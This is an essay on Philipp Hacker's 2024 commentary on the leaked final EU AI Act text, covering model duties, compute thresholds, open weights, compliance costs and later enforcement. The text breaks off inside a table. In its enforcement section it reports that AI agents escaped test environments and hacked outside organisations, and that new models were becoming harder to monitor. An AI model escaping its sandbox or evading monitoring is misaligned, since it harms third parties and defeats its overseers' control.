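# Philipp Hacker's 2024 commentary on the final trilogue text of the EU AI Act

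## What Hacker was commenting on, and his overall verdict

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act is a regulation that governs the sale and use of AI in the EU and applies directly in every member state. On 23 January 2024, while the Act was still a draft, the German law professor Philipp Hacker published *Comments on the Final Trilogue Version of the AI Act*. A trilogue is the negotiation in which the European Parliament, the Council (which represents the national governments) and the European Commission settle the text of an EU law. The final trilogue text of the Act had leaked the day before Hacker published his comments. He judged the Act better than no Act, but he found that its rules for general-purpose AI models were too weak and that it fit poorly with existing laws on matters such as medical devices and credit.

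### How the Act is built

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by their use. In *Regulation 2024/1689/EU* (2024), EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level is high-risk systems, which either serve a sensitive area that the Act lists, such as law enforcement or credit scoring, or belong to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. The provider, who develops a system and places it on the market, must test a high-risk system, check its data for bias, design it for human oversight and take it through a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer, who uses the system in its own work, has fewer duties. Chatbots and deepfakes require little more than disclosure that AI is involved. Most systems, such as spam filters,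 fall in the lowest level and carry no duties.

Rules based on how AI is used are hard to apply to a model that has no particular use. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist in Munich and one of the inventors of the image generator Stable Diffusion, made this point at a press briefing with Hacker, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). He said that generative AI is an enabling technology with millions of possible applications, so lawmakers can hardly permit or forbid it as such. The Commission's 2021 proposal used risk levels. Parliament and Council then added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, as the Parliament's research service recounts in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). This chapter sorts models by capability. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies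 can build them into many products. Hacker mostly calls them "foundation models".

The chapter has two levels of duties, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists in *EU AI Act* (2024). Every provider of a general-purpose model must

- keep technical documentation, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own systems;
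- adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's term for general-purpose models with the most advanced capabilities, have further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by red teaming (deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully), assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission explains systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

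The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter of the two levels if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, so the total measures how much computation went into training the model. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a version of the law consolidated to July 2026. The Commission can change it without new legislation, through a delegated act, and can also place an individual model in the stricter level on other grounds. Providers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are exempt from some of the basic duties if the licence is free and open-source and the model poses no systemic risk.

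Much of this language is general, so the Act lets providers show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice, and the Commission can give such a code general validity across the EU. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models appeared in July 2025, a year and a half after Hacker wrote.

### From the December deal to the leaked text

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an official note on the compromise, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and four trilogues between June and October 2023 resolved some of the less controversial parts. Three more days of negotiation ended with a political agreement on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023.

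That agreement settled the main points, but officials spent the following weeks drafting the text. The version discussed here is stamped "21-01-2024 at 17h11" in the copy that the law firm Schönherr circulated as *AI-Act Draft* (2024), and national governments reportedly received it the same day. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* reports that on 22 January the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi posted an 892-page table showing the new wording beside the three institutions' earlier versions. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in the Parliament, published a 258-page consolidated text shortly afterwards. The Council's Belgian presidency did not officially share the compromise until 26 January, according to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024).

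Hacker published one day after the 258-page text leaked and three days before it was officially circulated. That left him little time to review it, but he had done preparatory work in December.

### Hacker and his four texts

Hacker holds the research chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). In 2025, he wrote *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* with Robert Kilian and Jana Costas, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation.

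His first reaction to the deal was the *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). The surviving version is dated 10 December, though the January commentary gives the date as 9 December. He did not yet have the legal text and says several times that one must wait for it. On 13 December he turned part of the statement into an article for the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Two days after the deal, the French company Mistral had released a strong open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, and Hacker used it to illustrate four gaps: safety standards for all foundation models, the treatment of open models, environmental impact and public investment. Even so, he called the deal "a commendable starting point". The commentary of 23 January is the first of these texts based on the actual wording. On 25 January he presented the same overall assessment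 to journalists at the briefing with Ommer and gave more of his reasoning.

The final wording changed Hacker's assessment of the deal between December and January. In his December statement he listed alignment with existing sector law among the deal's good parts, but warned that the final text might still regulate medical AI, credit scoring and insurance twice. By January this overlap was first on his list of criticisms. He had also praised the deal for taking a first step on sustainability, but at the briefing he said that almost all of it had been dropped, except for a duty to provide information on the energy consumption of general-purpose models, and called this a missed opportunity. He was more satisfied on copyright, where he found that the new text provided a clarification he had asked for: the training summary need not cover individual data points, which he had said would cost far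 too much.

### Better than no Act

In the commentary, Hacker gives three reasons for preferring the Act to no Act. First, it sets minimum rules for foundation models. At the Science Media Center Germany briefing, he described these rules as narrowly tailored and relatively proportionate, and said that they adopt certain AI safety practices. Second, the Act limits remote biometric identification, such as the use of facial recognition on crowds. He considered these limits too weak but better than nothing. Third, the Act provides for codes written with industry. Companies and developers know their own fields, so a code that they draft and the Commission approves can turn vague provisions into rules that a particular sector can apply.

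Hacker's approval depended on work that nobody had yet done. He compared the Act to a half-timbered house whose frame was up but whose walls still had to be filled in. Technical standards would have to give engineers concrete metrics in place of "fuzzy legal words", and official guidelines would have to give examples of what the law allows. He said all of this needed to be ready by the time the rules took effect.

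Hacker sets three main criticisms against these three reasons. The Act adds to existing sector law without coordinating with it, which creates bureaucracy that hinders innovation. It leaves the supervision of biometric identification to national authorities, with no reliable European check where the rule of law is weak. It also costs small firms too much.

Hacker worried about compliance costs for small and medium-sized firms with high-risk systems. He said at the briefing that large companies can pay, and so can start-ups that build top-end foundation models, because developing such a model is so expensive anyway. The December statement cites an estimate by The Future Society, a think tank, that compliance would add roughly 1% to the development costs of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. Hacker disliked the label "high-risk" and would have preferred "high impact", because the category covers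 fields like medicine and education, where Europe is short of skilled staff and urgently needs AI. Ommer shared his concern about smaller firms and said, by his own account polemically, that they feared needing more lawyers than developers. Neither man offered figures for such firms. Hacker referred to what people in Berlin's start-up scene kept telling him, which is better evidence that they are worried than of what compliance would cost them.

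Hacker counts the model rules among the Act's merits as a minimum of protection, but later in the same commentary he finds them too permissive. This is partly because he compares them with different alternatives. In December the alternative was self-regulation, which he thought "inefficient and dangerous" for foundation models, and compared with that any binding minimum is a gain. But he wanted every model to face further duties, including cybersecurity and red teaming, and compared with those the same minimum was "a tiger too toothless". He also judged the two levels of rules differently. He called the list of duties for systemic-risk models "fairly comprehensive and good", but objected that the compute threshold excluded too many capable models.

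Some tension remains, because "relatively proportionate" is an odd description of rules that omit the protections Hacker considers most urgent. He comes closest to resolving it in his last answer at the briefing, when the moderator asked what mattered most. He replied that lawmakers should concentrate on the few areas where AI can do serious harm to society, and named biological and chemical terrorism and cybersecurity. Elsewhere he would rely more on laws that attach to results, such as anti-discrimination and liability law, and prescribe fewer of the developer's individual steps. On this view the Act is too soft on powerful models and too heavy almost everywhere else, so his complaints about weak model rules and about bureaucracy no longer conflict. This does not fully fit his position in December, when he also wanted every foundation model to have safeguards against hate speech and fake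 news, a much broader set of concerns than terrorism and cyberattacks. He modelled those safeguards in part on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

### The forecast and the vote

In late January it was still not certain that the Act would pass. Germany, France and Italy had mounted what Hacker called fundamental opposition in the last weeks of the negotiations, and a journalist at the briefing asked whether they could still block the text. Hacker put the chance that it would pass at 85%. According to people he had spoken to, the three countries lacked the votes to stop it alone and would need other sceptics, above all Hungary. He did not expect the German government to use its political capital to side with Hungary against its other partners. He saw a small chance that France, perhaps with Germany, would press for a delay to improve the text. With European elections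 approaching, a delay could have prevented the Act from passing, and he quoted a Brussels saying that whoever wants a law later really wants no law. Ommer added that governments determined to delay the Act could have done so in December.

The opposition soon gave way, and all 27 member states endorsed the text on 2 February, as White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024) records. The Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council gave its formal approval on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Hacker's forecast was right, though we cannot tell from a single outcome whether 85% or 95% was the right figure.

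The Act's rules take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 (European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

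### Draft and final article numbers

The article numbers in the commentary do not match those in the law in force. The negotiators had inserted new articles between existing ones by adding letters to the numbers, and the published Act renumbers everything.

| Subject | Leaked draft | Published Act |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities along the AI value chain | 28 | 25 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | 29a | 27 |
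| Classification of systemic-risk models | 52a | 51 |
| Duties of all providers of general-purpose models | 52c | 53 |
| Extra duties for systemic-risk models | 52d | 55 |
| Codes of practice | 52e | 56 |
| Systems and models already on the market | 83 | 111 |
| Entry into force and application | 85 | 113 |

Some article numbers refer to different provisions in the leaked and published texts of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 53 covers regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for new AI systems) in the leaked text's contents list, but sets out the basic duties of model providers in the published Act. The annexes were also renumbered, so the list of product safety laws that Hacker cites as Annex II is now Annex I.

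## Which duties should apply to every general-purpose model

The four duties that the Act places on every general-purpose model mostly require providers to write things down. The technical documentation includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and energy use in training. The copyright policy must explain how the provider will respect rightholders who have opted out of AI training. Hacker thought this reasonable, arguing that only a company that systematically infringes copyright would refuse to have such a policy. A provider can fulfil all these duties and still release a model that helps people write malware.

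In December 2023, Hacker had also counted watermarking among the minimum standards for models. The final Act places that duty on providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the AI Omnibus gave providers extra time to comply for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

### What Hacker wanted to add

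Hacker wanted cybersecurity rules for every model, because a backdoor in a model can spread to every application that uses it. He also wanted mandatory red teaming for every model, since he thought even smaller ones could help someone prepare a cyberattack or a biological or chemical attack. The December deal already required red teaming for systemic-risk models, and he wanted outsiders to take part in that testing.

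Hacker also proposed that every provider run a compliance system to keep its model's outputs legal in each member state where people can use the model. He thought companies of different sizes could manage this, including Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

Two mechanisms from the DSA would have supported this system. Under notice-and-action, anyone can report illegal content to the service that hosts it, and the service must decide what to do about it. Trusted flaggers are expert organisations, such as registered NGOs, whose reports get priority. The analogy with platforms is imperfect because a chatbot may give the next user the same illegal answer, so its provider would have to filter or retrain the model rather than delete a single post. Hacker did not explain in either of his December texts how much a provider would have to change after a single notice.

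Finally, Hacker wanted vetted researchers to have a right to access models, as Article 40 of the DSA gives them access to data from the largest platforms. He welcomed the companies' own safety research, but wrote on Verfassungsblog that outsiders had to check the results, as is normal in science. He did not want to leave the checking to regulators, whom he called "notoriously resource-constrained".

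### The least-cost avoider

Hacker defended rules for models by drawing on the economic analysis of law, which holds that a duty to prevent harm should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a model has a security flaw and a thousand companies build products on it. If the law regulates only the products, each company has to find the flaw and work around it, usually without access to the training data. The model's maker can fix it once for everyone. Leaving models unregulated therefore shifts the cost of safety to companies that are worse placed to bear it, and each of them has to pay it separately.

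The argument works when one repair by the maker costs less than all the downstream repairs together. It also depends on the same repair suiting every product, which is plausible for a backdoor and much less so for bias. At the Science Media Center Germany briefing, Hacker discussed an employer who uses a biased model to rank job applicants. The employer is liable under German equal-treatment law even without intending to discriminate. It can hardly repair the model, but it can filter the results to make them less discriminatory. It also knows what the job requires, while the model's maker does not. Because each party can do something the other cannot, it is less obvious who the least-cost avoider is.

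### The case for self-regulation

Germany, France and Italy wanted to leave the models themselves largely to self-regulation. Their resistance became open at a Council working group meeting on 9 November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The firm attributes the three governments' change of position to pressure from national AI companies, and says Aleph Alpha and Mistral were particularly worried about excessive regulation.

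Later that month, Italy, France and Germany proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, where the risks lie, and avoid imposing untested norms on the underlying technology. Every developer of a foundation model would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report breaches to it. Developers would face no sanctions at first. If they repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements, lawmakers could add sanctions after studying what had gone wrong.

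This proposal had advantages. It applied to every foundation model, with no compute threshold. Its examples of what a model card should contain included red-teaming results, whereas the Act requires documentation of such testing only for systemic-risk models. It also let lawmakers learn from experience before fixing penalties. But it set no minimum level of safety, and a developer could ignore the code for some time with few consequences. To show the weakness of voluntary codes, Hacker cites the EU's code on disinformation, which Twitter left after it changed owners.

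Ommer accepted the need for transparency and compared AI with medicine, where regulators can inspect a drug and its maker still earns plenty of money. But he doubted that the law had to spell out every duty of a model's maker. He reasoned that a company liable for its product will not want to build it on an unsafe model, so model makers who want customers will have to offer some assurance. If he is right, holding those companies liable for their products achieves much of what Hacker wanted from regulating model makers directly.

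That mechanism depends on customers who can judge a model and switch to another. Hacker mentioned market concentration and unequal information as reasons lawmakers had begun to regulate the development process. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone else carries out with the same model. Hacker's case for binding rules is therefore strongest on cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weaker on faults that a customer would notice and complain about.

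Ommer also worried that regulation would create a "moat" around the large companies. They already have legal and compliance departments, for which the Act is one more routine task, while a small firm may decide that the risk is too great.

### Where the 1% figure comes from

Hacker answered concerns about cost by citing an estimate that compliance would amount to roughly 1% of development costs. The figure comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo written as the final trilogue approached. The think tank estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the Parliament's position, the strictest set of model rules then under negotiation, and compared it with the total investment needed to build a model.

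| Estimate per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

For the smaller model, The Future Society based the cost of internal evaluations on five extra staff working for three months on San Francisco salaries. For the external evaluation, it assumed outside experts at $3,000 a day and a 10% chance that the model fails and needs a second round. The documentation figure draws mainly on the Commission's 2021 estimates for high-risk systems. These assumptions are cautious, but The Future Society called its sums "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and used them to argue for stricter rules.

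The investment figure is less conservative. It includes about €41 million for a year's labour, which the think tank derived from half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs and applied to models of every size. A company with fewer staff would invest less, so compliance would make up a larger share of its investment. But even with no labour costs, the share for a 10^24 model would be only about 4%. It would rise further for a company that rented its chips, because the estimate assumes that developers buy them.

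The table also gives some numerical support to Ommer's moat argument. Investment grows about 33-fold between the two model sizes while compliance costs do not double, so the smaller developer spends a share of its investment on compliance that is about 19 times as large. At 1.34%, that share is still a small barrier. But The Future Society made no estimate for models below 10^24 FLOP, and Hacker wanted his duties to cover every foundation model. Under the memo's scaling method, hardware and energy for a 10^23 FLOP model would cost about €1.9 million. A compliance bill of several hundred thousand euros would be a serious expense for a small team building such a model.

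The Future Society also did not price Hacker's proposals for notice-and-action, trusted flaggers or researcher access, all of which would cost money for as long as a model stayed in use. It left out filtering harmful speech because companies commonly did that already. The estimate is decent support for requiring red teaming and documentation from developers of models like the 2023 ChatGPT, but it does not show that Hacker's whole package would be cheap for everyone.

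Later evidence has not settled the matter. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that a high-risk system costs roughly $600,000 to bring into compliance and another $100,000 a year. High-risk systems are a different kind of product from general-purpose models, but the initial cost is of the same order as The Future Society's estimate. A commentator quoted by TechRepublic said that start-ups struggle most with the documentation because they lack in-house lawyers, but the quoted remarks include no cost estimate.

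### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice of July 2025 has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, but it contains nearly everything Hacker wanted to apply to all providers, including model evaluations and protection against model theft. Its deadlines for reporting incidents include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Code could hardly have closed the gap Hacker criticised, because the Act itself imposes the safety duties only on providers of systemic-risk models.

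The copyright chapter requires slightly more than documentation. Signatories promise technical safeguards to stop their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works, and they must give rightholders a contact point for complaints. These measures are a limited version of the output controls and notices Hacker had in mind, and they cover only copyright.

Hacker got most of what he wanted on outside testing for the strongest models. The safety chapter requires independent external evaluators as well as the company's own tests. A provider does not need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators in time and found none. The second exception could matter because few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models.

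Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the Code, but Meta refused. Under the Act, unlike the three governments' 2023 plan, a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

Hacker called the Commission's power to give a code general validity "an excellent development". The Commission does not appear to have used that power. In August 2025 it took the weaker step of assessing the Code as an adequate voluntary way to show compliance. The Code was still optional at the end of 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler (2026) writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers can sign it or comply with its three chapters in another way. Signatories have nevertheless gained some legal certainty.

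The training-data summary ended up much closer to what Hacker wanted. At the briefing he welcomed the final text's requirement of a summary by dataset and the plan for an official template, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed data and user data, in more general terms. For material collected from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small firms. This gives somewhat more detail than a list of datasets. A newspaper can find out that a developer collected material from its site, but not which articles the developer used.

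### Illegal outputs and access for researchers

The Act did not extend the DSA's notice-and-action rules to models. Those rules apply to services that store content their users supply. They cover an AI-generated image once somebody posts it on a social network, but a chatbot's answer in a private conversation fits the definition poorly. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and the DSA requires the largest search engines to assess systemic risks and give vetted researchers access to data. Users would still lack the reporting mechanism that Hacker proposed.

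Researchers also did not gain a general right of access to models. Under the Code, providers of systemic-risk models should give some independent evaluators free access after release. This helps, but providers have considerable influence over who qualifies, whereas a public authority vets researchers under Article 40 of the DSA.

The AI Omnibus added two bans to Article 5 of the Act. The first covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

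These bans apply regardless of how much computation went into the underlying model, so they cover small image generators that the systemic-risk rules do not. They partly meet Hacker's demand for safeguards that do not depend on a model's size, but they address only two kinds of content and omit the hate speech and disinformation he had also named. They also apply to AI systems and their use, the approach Ommer and the three governments preferred.

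### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. This time, it expected companies to have their documentation ready and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions.

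Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to external evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She did not name the companies but said they included some developers of the most advanced models.

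The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A year after the duty to publish summaries of training data began to apply, many had published only thin summaries or none. Some of these gaps may have been lawful, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the Commission had to send formal requests to companies that had not published the template or had ignored informal questions about copyright. This supports Hacker's view that voluntary cooperation would not be enough. A company that fails to answer a formal request can be fined. If a company breaches the model rules themselves, the Commission can evaluate the model, order specific measures and fine the company up to 3% of its annual turnover.

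It is less certain that the AI Office has enough expert staff to use these powers. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. But in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, signatories including The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Hacker had made the same point in 2023, writing "Trust, but verify" when he asked for researcher access.

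The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked outside organisations. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the Commission was demanding answers from both companies by 12 October. In November, Uuk summarised a report that the Commission had asked for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

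It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes during testing, since the Act exempts research. Hacker praised that exemption in December 2023 but found its limits "somewhat ambiguous", although he was thinking of academics who publish their models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the two companies' replies.

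## Which models face the stricter rules: compute, open weights and fine-tuning

The safety duties behind the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic apply only to systemic-risk models. A model legally counts as one if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a stand-in.

A provider whose model passes the compute threshold, or will pass it, has two weeks to notify the Commission. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide to the model chapter, notes that Recital 112 lets the provider submit evidence that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays subject to the stricter rules.

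The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act presumes a high market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a small but capable model, but the Commission has to justify doing so, whereas the provider of a model above the threshold has to show why the rules should not apply.

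Hacker thought the threshold of 10^25 FLOP was too high. To his knowledge, in December 2023 only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. He wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act, which would have added GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, models that he thought already showed systemic risks.

Article 51 lets the Commission amend the threshold only in response to technological developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, so that it reflects the state of the art. Hacker argued that the threshold had been wrong from the start, which may not count as a technological development. A year later, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave him a better argument for changing it.

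### DeepSeek-V3 and the two thresholds

The compute needed to train a language model, measured in arithmetic steps, is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For each token, each parameter is used in about two steps when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process corrects the model. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case only those parameters count.

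DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's technical report says that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The training compute for DeepSeek's model was about three times Hacker's threshold and a third of the Act's. DeepSeek would have needed to train the same model on about 45 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs.

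DeepSeek nevertheless reported that V3 outperformed other open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training the Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much compute as V3. If DeepSeek's results are a fair guide, the presumption applied only to the less capable of the two models.

### Did the most powerful models escape?

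Hacker warned that if the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOPs, the majority of powerful models would have to meet only the minimum standards. His count of models above the threshold was about right at the time. Epoch AI later estimated that four models released by the end of 2023 met or exceeded it: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Inflection-2.

The number of models above the threshold then grew quickly. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models from twelve developers. It has another 22 that the group thinks are probably below the threshold, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are on the list, but DeepSeek-V3 is not among the 33.

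Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, the two thresholds in dispute, 10^24 and 10^25, are about eighteen months of frontier growth apart. Hacker's warning was wrong about the largest models, because their developers kept spending more, but right about efficient ones. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably also below 10^25. Hacker's Verfassungsblog article had already pointed to a trend towards smaller, more potent models.

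Many of these estimates are rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. In its tests on models with known compute, this method is off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI estimates 1.1 × 10^25 for the first Mistral Large, so the true figure could easily be below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can demand the real figure from the provider, but it still has to check whether that figure is true. The November 2026 open letter that Uuk summarises lists compute use among the claims the EU should learn to verify.

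Hacker's threshold would also have given the AI Office more models to supervise. According to The Stack, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP by July 2025. The number above 10^24 must be between 33 and 201. Supervising that many would be a lot of work for an office that may already be short of experts.

### Pressure to raise the threshold

By contrast, France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. France's interest is easy to see, since Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would meet a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

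There is a reasonable argument for raising the threshold, because a fixed one brings more models under the stricter rules each year without any decision by lawmakers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would keep the number of covered models down for only a few years, though. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

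The Act's definition of systemic risk adds to the difficulty, because it refers to the capabilities of "the most advanced" models. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (December 2025), Hacker and Holweg distinguish two readings of this phrase, one in which regulators continually update the comparison and one in which it stays fairly fixed. Under the first, GPT-4 drops out of the stricter level once enough better models exist, although it is no safer than before. Hacker and Holweg prefer the second, partly because a company may maintain an old model less carefully after replacing it. Their reasoning also counts against raising the threshold, because that would release existing models from safety duties in the same way.

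The strength of this objection depends on what the rules are for. A model that could help an attacker in 2023 can still do so, and in that sense it is as risky as before. But it adds little danger if attackers can get a better model for free, and the supervisor may then do better to spend its time on newer models.

Others doubt that compute is the right measure. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that it may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as developers get better at fine-tuning, specialised small models and distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Training compute also leaves out the compute that reasoning models use while answering, which is part of why they perform better. The measure can also cover too many models. Epoch AI's list includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which are unlikely to be useful for writing malware.

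Hacker and Holweg accept that compute is a crude measure, but they say the same of the alternatives, including benchmark scores and parameter counts. Compute is more practical because a company can estimate it before training starts, whereas benchmark scores are available only once the model is trained. They would keep the presumption and correct its failures individually. For example, they would presume that a model distilled from one above the threshold has inherited that model's capabilities unless the evidence shows otherwise.

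The Commission's draft guidelines suggested that a model that can only write code is too narrow to count as general-purpose, however much compute went into it. Hacker and Holweg object that banks, hospitals and weapons run on code, so a model that writes it can do damage in all three. Cybersecurity was one of Hacker's main concerns in 2024, so this exclusion could matter more to him than a modest change in the compute threshold.

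The review of the threshold has been slow. The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and letting providers rebut the presumption. An internal note from early 2026 listed the review among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

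The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by December 2026, so neither Hacker nor the two governments had got what they wanted. The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act before it takes effect, so any change would have been public well in advance.

### Open weights

The Act exempts providers of open models from two of the four basic duties. They do not have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or prepare information for companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, and systemic-risk models get no exemption. A developer can therefore release an open model the size of DeepSeek-V3 without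 any duty under the model rules to test whether it is dangerous, unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

In his December statement, Hacker first recommended banning the release of weights for models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Companies would instead offer hosted access, with users sending requests to the provider's servers. His main reason was that anyone who downloads a model can easily remove its safety training, and he added on Verfassungsblog that this can even happen by accident. He compared such models to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The ban was to last at least until developers knew how to build in safety features that survive modification. Hacker wanted to combine it with access for vetted researchers, so that models that were already closed would become more open.

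Hacker's December proposals are not fully consistent. In the same statement, he asks for minimum standards for open models from 10^24 FLOP, but a ban on open models from 10^23 FLOP would leave none to regulate, unless he meant the standards as a fallback. On Verfassungsblog, he suggested either 10^23 FLOP or performance equal to GPT-3.5 as a possible threshold for the ban, although the same article puts ChatGPT at around 10^24 FLOP.

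By the January commentary he was more careful. He now wrote that one "may even consider" a restriction, placed it at 10^24, and noted Stanford research that pointed the other way. For open models of different sizes, the change would have made a considerable difference:

| Open-weight model | Training compute (FLOP) | December ban, 10^23 | January restriction, 10^24 | Act's presumption, 10^25 |
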